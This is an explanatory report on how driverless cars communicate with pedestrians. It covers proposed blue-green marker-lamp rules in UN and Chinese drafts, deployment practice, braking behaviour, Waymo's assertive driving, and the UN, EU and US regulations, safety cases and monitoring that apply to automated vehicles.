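Many countries base their vehicle rules on UN regulations, and a UN task force has been drafting one for marker lamps. The UN's working party on lighting discussed the plan in October 2025. Its chair and the experts from France, Japan and the parts suppliers' association wanted the lamps to be visible from every side, so that all road users, including pedestrians, could see them, not just the police (UNECE, *TF AVSR*, 2025).

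The drafts have since changed on whether cars must have the lamps. In June 2026 GTB, an expert group on vehicle lighting, proposed technical specifications in *ADS marker lamps* (2026) that made front and rear lamps mandatory on cars, vans, lorries and buses. Front lamps would have an intensity of 50 to 300 candela by day and 10 to 125 at night, and rear lamps would be dimmer. (A candle gives about one candela.) GTB's September draft would let manufacturers leave the lamps off, because its installation rules apply only to vehicles that have them. It also includes a tentative statement that nothing prevents a ban on using the lamps, which would leave countries free to forbid them.

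Other points were also open in 2026. Some are technical, such as where day ends and night begins for the purpose of dimming, or whether tractors should be included. Others affect what people on the street would see:

- **Parked cars.** In July the task force asked governments whether the lamps should work when a vehicle is parked (UNECE's *AV signalling* (2026)). If they stay dark until the car sets off, a cyclist riding past a row of empty cars can't tell which of them might pull out by itself.
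- **Indicators.** A turquoise lamp built into the same unit as an amber indicator could make the indicator harder to see. Japan would allow the combination if the marker goes out on the side that is flashing.
- **Roof lamps.** The task force had not decided whether to allow a lamp on the roof as an alternative. One on the roof would be easier to see over parked cars.
- **Replacing other lamps.** Members also discussed whether marker lamps could take the place of daytime running lights, which would change the colour of a car's whole front end.

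According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the task force had also discussed Japanese comments on whether the lamps comply with the Vienna Convention, an international road-traffic treaty. The task force planned to finish its text on 22 September and present it in October as an informal document, which is still far from an adopted regulation.

### China's draft standard

On 20 October 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft of its mandatory standard for vehicle lighting. 新华网's *国标拟新增自动驾驶系统标志灯要求 L2及以下禁用* (2026) reports that only vehicles with a Level 3 or higher system could have marker lamps. Those vehicles would have to keep the lamps off while using Level 2 assistance or below.

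| | UN draft (September 2026) | Chinese draft (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Blue-green | Blue-green |
| Switching | Automatic, when the ADS is driving | Automatic, with no manual control |
| Must vehicles have the lamps? | No | Press reports differ |
| Position | Front, rear and sides, with a roof lamp under discussion | Front and rear in pairs, plus sides |
| Next step | Discussion by the UN lighting group | Comments until 19 December 2026 |
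| Proposed start | None given | 1 January 2028 |

The Chinese press disagrees about whether a Level 3 car would have to carry the lamps. 刘 writes that such vehicles 应选装 them, an odd phrase that combines "shall" with the usual term for fitting optional equipment. IT之家's *ADS标志灯选装细则明确，仅具备L3级及以上自动驾驶系统车辆才允许安装“小蓝灯”* (2026) states that only these vehicles may have them. A detailed post by 互联网的一些事, *重磅！智驾“小蓝灯”迎来新规，L3及以上车型才能安装智驾标志灯* (2026), uses a phrase that means "may optionally fit". The lamps are therefore more likely to be optional, but only the official text can settle this, and the ministry may still change that text after the consultation.

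Whether the lamps are mandatory matters a great deal to pedestrians. If every car with an ADS must have them, a car with no lamp lit has a human driver, and pedestrians can trust what they see of the driver. If the lamps are optional, a car with no lamp lit may be driving itself, and pedestrians can be sure who is driving only when a lamp is lit. The UN draft of September has the same weakness.

The Chinese draft also protects the colour. 互联网的一些事 reports that vehicles could not show similar shades even when parked or off public roads. New models would have to comply from the start date, but models already approved could stay in production under the old rules until the 37th month, which would be January 2031.

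The draft would also bar lamps from displaying text, except for illuminated logos, and from showing patterns that form expressive human faces, animal faces or other human-like figures. 刘 describes the ban on faces as applying to lamps in general, while 互联网的一些事 limits it to the front and rear position lamps. Either way, China would choose a lamp that identifies the driver over the smiling cars and written messages that researchers have tested.

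### How blue lights lose their meaning

China is writing these rules after several carmakers had already used the signal on cars with Level 2 driver assistance, where the human is still the driver. 界面新闻 describes small blue lights on mirror housings, in rear lamp clusters and on roofs, with no common rules for their brightness or when they came on.

Smith found cars with turquoise lights in a Chinese shopping mall. They came from more than one manufacturer, and none could drive itself. He argues that nobody can rely on the colour if any car can show it without an engaged automated driving system. A pedestrian who wonders whether the person asleep inside should be awake would get the answer "maybe no but also maybe yes".

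Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 cars on a street are driving themselves with their lamps lit. If no other car has the lamps, every lit lamp is correct. If 100 of the other cars are using driver assistance and show the same light, only 10 of the 110 lit lamps, or one in 11, belong to a car that is driving itself. A pedestrian who has learned that the person behind a lit lamp can safely look at a phone would be wrong about the other 100 cars, where somebody should be watching the road.

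The real proportions in China could be worse. According to ministry data cited by 界面新闻, more than 70% of passenger cars, presumably new ones, had Level 2 assistance in 2026, while the first Level 3 models were only starting demonstrations in limited areas. Most of those Level 2 cars may have had no blue light, but a small number with one would be enough to outnumber the cars that drive themselves.

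From 27 July 2026 the ministry stopped accepting applications for new passenger models with factory-fitted blue lights. The standardisation institute gave glare at night as one reason, along with the cutting in and close following. The lights also broke the existing standard, which allows only white, red, yellow and amber on civilian vehicles. Hu Chuan, an engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told 上海证券报 (*汽车自动驾驶系统标志灯将有统一标尺*, 2026) that the lamp itself matters less than whether it has a clear and necessary meaning in traffic.

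Cars already sold with the lights are harder to deal with. According to 界面新闻, the industry expects manufacturers to switch the lights off or modify them through software updates, and perhaps to compensate owners. Smith also wants regulators to watch for imported cars and for lamps that owners add themselves, which a carmaker's software update would not affect.

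## How do operators and regulators plan for pedestrians who expect a driver?

Most pedestrians will meet driverless cars long before marker lamps are common, so how companies introduce the cars and how the cars drive matter a lot. A company entering a new city usually starts with safety drivers, then leaves the driver's seat empty, begins charging for rides, and adds more cars and streets. AAMVA (2026), the association of American state motor-vehicle agencies, favours a gradual approach like this, in which cars start in controlled, well-mapped places and spread as safety data accumulate.

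### What testing with a safety driver leaves out

Supervised testing can show whether the software detects pedestrians and brakes for them, but not how pedestrians treat an empty seat, because anyone who looks sees a person at the wheel. A pedestrian may wave at the safety driver, who may nod back out of habit. The recording will then show a smooth crossing that depended partly on a nod no one will be there to give once the seat is empty.

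More supervised miles won't reveal how pedestrians behave only when the driver's seat is empty. Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 would step out to test an empty car, but nobody would do so with a person at the wheel. A million supervised encounters would then contain no examples. But 3,000 encounters with the seat empty and no such cases would give about 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

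Simulations can have the same gap. If engineers base their simulated pedestrians on recordings of people who could see a safety driver, the simulated pedestrians will behave as though someone were at the wheel.

The lack of a driver may not matter much for ordinary crossings. In the Leeds virtual-reality experiment, people crossed in front of a car with no driver about as often as in front of one with an attentive driver. Rarer reactions are the bigger concern. For example, some of the people Nordhoff's team interviewed waved at driverless cars, always let them go first, or cut them off.

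Before launch, a company can make its tests more like driverless service by moving the supervisor to the passenger seat. Unlike in a hidden-driver study, the driver's seat is then actually empty and the software drives. But some pedestrians will still see the supervisor through the glass and assume that person is driving.

### Empty seats, paying riders and new cities

A reporter for Tech Brew (2023) took five driverless Waymo rides in San Francisco in June 2023 and saw pedestrians and drivers keep their distance from the car. They seemed nervous about whether it would slow for a crosswalk or how it would handle a four-way stop. This is one passenger's impression, but it matches what Nordhoff's interviewees said about being more cautious. The article also mentions plans for features that would let people near the car "know what it's thinking about".

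Paid service changes what the cars do as well as how many there are. A taxi stops at the kerb, waits for a rider and pulls out again, often many times a day. Pedestrians therefore meet more stationary cars, and they can't tell from a stationary car's movement that it is about to set off.

As driverless services expand, they reach pedestrians who have never seen a driverless car. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 American cities and that its cars keep encountering situations they are not prepared for. Pedestrians' habits also vary from place to place. In Lee's street study, pedestrians commonly crossed without stopping first in Leeds but rarely did so in Munich. Software tuned to one of those cities could easily mispredict what pedestrians will do in the other, and those pedestrians could misjudge the car.

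### Braking so that pedestrians notice

Without a driver, a car shows what it will do mainly through how it drives. The experiments described earlier suggest that cars can help pedestrians by braking early, stopping well short of the crossing, and staying still until the pedestrian is clear.

The woman is at the crossing again, and a car is approaching at 25 mph. It can brake firmly or half as hard, and either way it will stop 5 metres short of her path. We assume she recognises that it is slowing once it is down to 20 mph.

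| | Firm braking (3 m/s²) | Gentle braking (1.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from her when braking starts | 26 m | 47 m |
| Distance from her when she recognises the slowing | 18 m | 32 m |
| Time from then until the car stops | 3.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Time for the car to reach her if it stopped braking at that moment | 2.0 s | 3.5 s |

Gentle braking doubles the time she has to watch the car slow down. It also makes a mistake less dangerous. She needs 2.4 seconds to cross the lane. If she steps out in front of the gently braking car and it then stops braking, she can still get across, with about a second to spare for reacting. If the car had been braking harder, she would still be in the lane when it arrived.

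The benefit of braking early and gently depends on the pedestrian noticing that the car is slowing, and gentle braking may be harder to notice. If she noticed only when the car had slowed to 15 mph, it would be 20 metres away, and she would have noticed about 0.4 seconds later than if it had kept its speed for longer and then braked firmly.

The car that brakes gently also takes 1.9 seconds longer to stop, counting from the point 47 metres away. A pedestrian who refuses to move until it has stopped waits that much longer, and most people in Lyu's experiment set off only when the car had stopped or nearly stopped. The riders and anyone driving behind lose the same time. Many human drivers accept this delay at crossings. In the 2023 zebra-crossing study, drivers who met pedestrians slowed at an average of about 0.9 metres per second squared, more gently than either car in the table.

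Stopping farther back also gives a pedestrian time to walk clear if the car pulls away. She can't do so if it starts 2 metres short of her path, but from 5 metres it takes 2.2 seconds to reach her. If she takes a third of a second to react, she can walk about 2.7 metres before it arrives, which is more than the width of a car.

### "Confidently assertive" cars in San Francisco

Commercial pressure can instead lead operators to make their cars more assertive. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive cars become disruptive.

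Marc Schreiber, a pedestrian, told the paper that a Waymo startled him by accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. He guessed correctly that the company had made its software more aggressive. WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets* describes a similar case, in which William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had cleared the crossing. Waymo said that assertiveness helps its cars blend in and makes them more predictable.

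A driverless car that waits for every person standing near a kerb holds up traffic, and pedestrians can't tell whether it is waiting for them or is stuck. If it drives the way local drivers do, pedestrians can apply what they already know about cars.

Creeping forward is a poor habit for driverless cars to copy from human drivers. When a human driver edges forward, a pedestrian can often look at his face to check whether he has seen her. Some pedestrians at Stanford tried this when the hidden-driver car crept forward. When an empty car creeps forward, pedestrians are left unsure whether it has detected them and have no driver to look at.

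Ludwick's argument also doesn't require cars to be equally assertive with everyone. A taxi can take its turn promptly at a four-way stop and still wait until a person on foot has reached the far kerb. The delay would be a few seconds, and pedestrians lack the protection that a car gives its occupants.

Software updates make the problem worse. Schreiber had learned to expect Waymos to follow traffic law strictly, and discovered on the street that they had changed. An update can change a whole fleet within days, whereas a human driver's habits usually change slowly and affect only one car. No regulator has to test whether pedestrians notice the change. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) also argues that updates alter a system's behaviour in ways that periodic certification cannot track.

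### What the United Nations rules require

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The rules have two versions because countries regulate cars under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

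Under these rules, a system must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. The draft that the forum's working party approved in January also required that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The system must detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The American organisation Consumer Reports (2026) lists further requirements in the draft, including obeying traffic rules, reacting properly to emergency vehicles and not disrupting traffic unreasonably.

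None of these requirements sets a number for how early a car should brake for a pedestrian or how far away it should stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, a co-chair of the group that wrote the rules, explained that the rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

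The human benchmark leaves open whether a driverless car must replace the signals a driver gives pedestrians. A competent and careful driver sometimes waves a pedestrian across or nods to show he has seen her. The benchmark concerns how safe the driving is, so a manufacturer could argue that a car meets it without replacing either signal. That argument is good if the car brakes early and clearly, but weaker if the car is standing still in a car park.

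A draft guidance document explains how to apply the rules. It adds no obligations, and the forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Three parts of the draft matter most to people on foot:

- **Disrupting traffic.** Britain proposed wording in April 2026 to make clear that ordinary interaction is allowed even when other road users have to adapt their speed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) gives the examples as using an on-ramp, slowing for traffic lights and waiting at an unprotected turn. All three concern vehicles. A company could cite the rule against disruption to justify a more assertive car, so an example of a car waiting for a hesitant pedestrian would be useful.
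- **Instructions from officials.** The system should have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from police and other "road safety agents", such as an order to pull over, give way or avoid a road. A manufacturer may rely on remote staff, or let the officer drive the car. GlobalAutoRegs lists lights, sirens, audio messages and written signs as ways to give these instructions. The list doesn't mention hand signals, although officers commonly use them to direct traffic at a junction.
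- **Realistic pedestrians.** Tests should include a sufficiently broad range of the behaviour that other road users show in the places where the system will drive. The draft encourages manufacturers to provide calculations that justify the number of participants. On a natural reading, the range should include people who wave at the car or wait for a nod, but a manufacturer that tests only with someone in the driving seat won't see how they react to an empty one.

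The first version of the rules does not cover external displays. The UN group has listed them for a second phase, with proposals due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs summarises the plan). The agenda for that phase's first meeting, in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, includes interactions with other road users.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said Regulation No. 185 was expected to enter into force about a month after its adoption. But the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July still called it a draft, and quoted the treaty's rules for countries that disagree with a regulation or don't intend to apply it. Countries normally have six months to object, so the regulation is unlikely to apply before the end of January 2027.

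### Europe's tests and other vehicles

The European Union already had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to EUR-Lex, which publishes EU law, the rules require manufacturers to document that their system poses no unreasonable safety risks to occupants and other road users throughout its lifetime.

While those rules were in draft, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety organisation, objected that the approval tests mostly examined how a vehicle behaves around other vehicles. It argued that this was inadequate for cities, where an automated vehicle encounters many kinds of pedestrian and cyclist. Regulators may have since acted on this criticism. But interactions with pedestrians are hard to test, because a dummy moving along a track can show whether a car brakes but not whether a person would have understood what the car was doing.

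### What binds a company in the United States

The global regulation doesn't change American law by itself. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains that each country is expected to begin its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and can give written notice if it can't. Sidley's lawyers think the United States "almost certainly will not" copy the text into its rules, though the text may influence American regulators and companies.

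Federal safety standards don't explicitly address fully driverless systems. Companies certify that their vehicles meet the standards, and NHTSA can investigate defects afterwards. A company needs an exemption to sell or run a vehicle that doesn't meet a standard. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), NHTSA asks for comments on how it should handle exemptions for commercial deployment. Consumer Reports wants these exemptions to be limited and based on evidence.

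NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary guidance on automated driving. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that will run for at least a year. The possible chapters cover dealings with emergency responders, driving behaviour, driverless deployment and accessible design, but none is devoted to pedestrians.

States have more direct control over where the cars drive. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment, while the state's Public Utilities Commission licenses companies to carry passengers. The department can also act quickly. In November it ordered Waymo to stop driving on California freeways, an order Waymo linked to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026).

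California has also partly addressed Geoffrey Fowler's complaint, as Ionescu summarizes it, that the state couldn't ticket a computer. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue its manufacturer a notice of noncompliance. The notice creates an official record of a failure to yield even when nobody is hurt, though it isn't a fine.

| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
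|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted, but probably not yet in force; will bind manufacturers in countries that apply it | Safe driving, traffic disruption, safety case, monitoring |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Adopted; each country decides how to use it | Largely the same |
| UN guidance document | Draft; adds no duties | How to interpret the two regulations |
| US crash-reporting order | Binding | Certain crashes involving automated cars |
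| NHTSA guidance | Voluntary; being rewritten | Possible chapters on emergency responders and driving behaviour |
| California permits and traffic notices | Binding in the state | Where and how companies may operate |

Congress could change this division of powers. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and aims to replace state-by-state rules with a federal framework. AAMVA wants states and cities to keep deciding what is safest on their streets. In a Consumer Reports survey from December 2024, 52% of American adults wanted their local government to keep its power over whether and how driverless cars operate, while 21% did not.

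### Putting the missing driver into a safety case

A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is free from unreasonable risk. The UN rules centre on the safety case, so a company would naturally use it to address the risk to pedestrians who expect a driver. The company might claim that these pedestrians face no unreasonable risk at crossings, and argue that they can tell from the car's braking that it will yield.

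The evidence would have to support each step of that argument. Braking data can show that the car slows early, but not whether pedestrians notice. Trials with members of the public can show this, as long as the driver's seat is empty. The company would also need to address cases where braking gives pedestrians no information, such as when a taxi is about to leave the kerb. It might then have to rely on the software to keep the car still whenever someone is close in front.

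UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for safety cases, includes a chapter on interaction with people and other road users. As with the UN rules, the company makes its own argument that the vehicle is safe, so the standard's effectiveness depends heavily on who checks that argument.

Consumer Reports warns that without independent review, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". AAMVA asks for third-party review and published summaries. A reviewer could ask whether any of the evidence about pedestrians came from cars with an empty driver's seat. A company's own engineers might not think to ask this after years of supervised testing.

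Under the UN guidance, a manufacturer also has to analyse the root cause of any collision during its road tests or an authority's confirmatory tests. If the system played a part, the manufacturer must show how it has dealt with the problem before approval. If the collision involved a pedestrian, a thorough analysis would cover what she thought the car was going to do, as well as whether the software had detected her.

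### "Wait until you can make eye contact"

NHTSA wrote its advice to pedestrians for cars with drivers. The agency advises them to stay out of the road until the driver has stopped and, if they can't see the driver, to "wait until you can make eye contact and the driver has stopped the car". The American Foundation for the Blind's *February 2026 Comments on NHTSA Safety Portfolio* (2026) quotes this advice as current.

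Pedestrians can follow half of this advice with a driverless car by waiting until it has stopped. The other half is impossible to follow, so anyone who took it literally would never cross in front of an empty taxi. The advice also includes the rule "if you can't see the driver, the driver can't see you". Reflections on the windscreen make this rule unreliable even for ordinary cars. It is wrong for a driverless car, whose cameras may detect a pedestrian who can see nobody inside.

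Better advice for pedestrians, whether or not a car has a driver, would be to wait until it has stopped, check the other lanes, and keep watching in case it moves. Eye contact could still be an extra check when there is a driver. At least in cities with driverless taxis, pedestrians would also need to know that a person in the left-hand seat may be a passenger.

The foundation points out that many blind pedestrians have never been able to follow the advice. It asks NHTSA to fund research on how driverless cars can signal planned and unexpected movements visually and audibly, and to include people with various disabilities in pedestrian tests. It notes that varying the size, appearance and behaviour of pedestrians in simulations should be relatively easy.

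Police and fire crews need more specific instructions than pedestrians, because they may have to stop a car, move it or direct it around a crash. California requires companies to give emergency services a plan for dealing with their driverless vehicles, and since July 2026 it has also required the cars to have a two-way voice link to a remote human. These measures help an officer who has time to walk up to the car, but are less useful to one directing traffic by hand in the middle of a junction, who needs every approaching car to respond immediately.

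Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026, partly because its taxis had trouble at intersections that people were controlling manually. The company fixed the cars with a software update, and police training could not have substituted for it. In one of the incidents that led to California's freeway ban, a Waymo tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

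### Does anyone count hesitation?

The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their systems after launch and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports describes three kinds of report in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends. In the United States, the federal order requires reports of certain crashes. Consumer Reports wants these to include whether remote staff were involved and how many miles the system had driven, because crash counts mean little without knowing how much the cars were driven. AAMVA also wants companies to publish near-misses and traffic violations.

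The public seems to want reports on more than crashes. In a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey, 89% of Americans agreed that companies should have to report collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety.

European Commission researchers have been testing measures that could warn of danger before a crash. Using recordings from a large American study of everyday driving, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, they checked how well each measure distinguished the crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

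Both measures detect when road users get too close, so they would miss most hesitation. Suppose a driverless taxi stops for a woman at a crossing. She looks for a driver, waits four seconds, waves the car on and finally crosses when it doesn't move. A system that looks for near-misses would treat this as a safe encounter because she and the car were never close to colliding. It would do the same if she gave up and walked to the next junction.

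Waymo's published safety figures cover crashes, and California's quarterly data include miles driven and stops for remote help. Neither includes how long pedestrians wait in front of a stopped taxi, how often they start to cross and step back, or how many wave it on. The cars' cameras and sensors can record all of this. Companies also have a commercial reason to study it, since pedestrians' hesitation delays riders.
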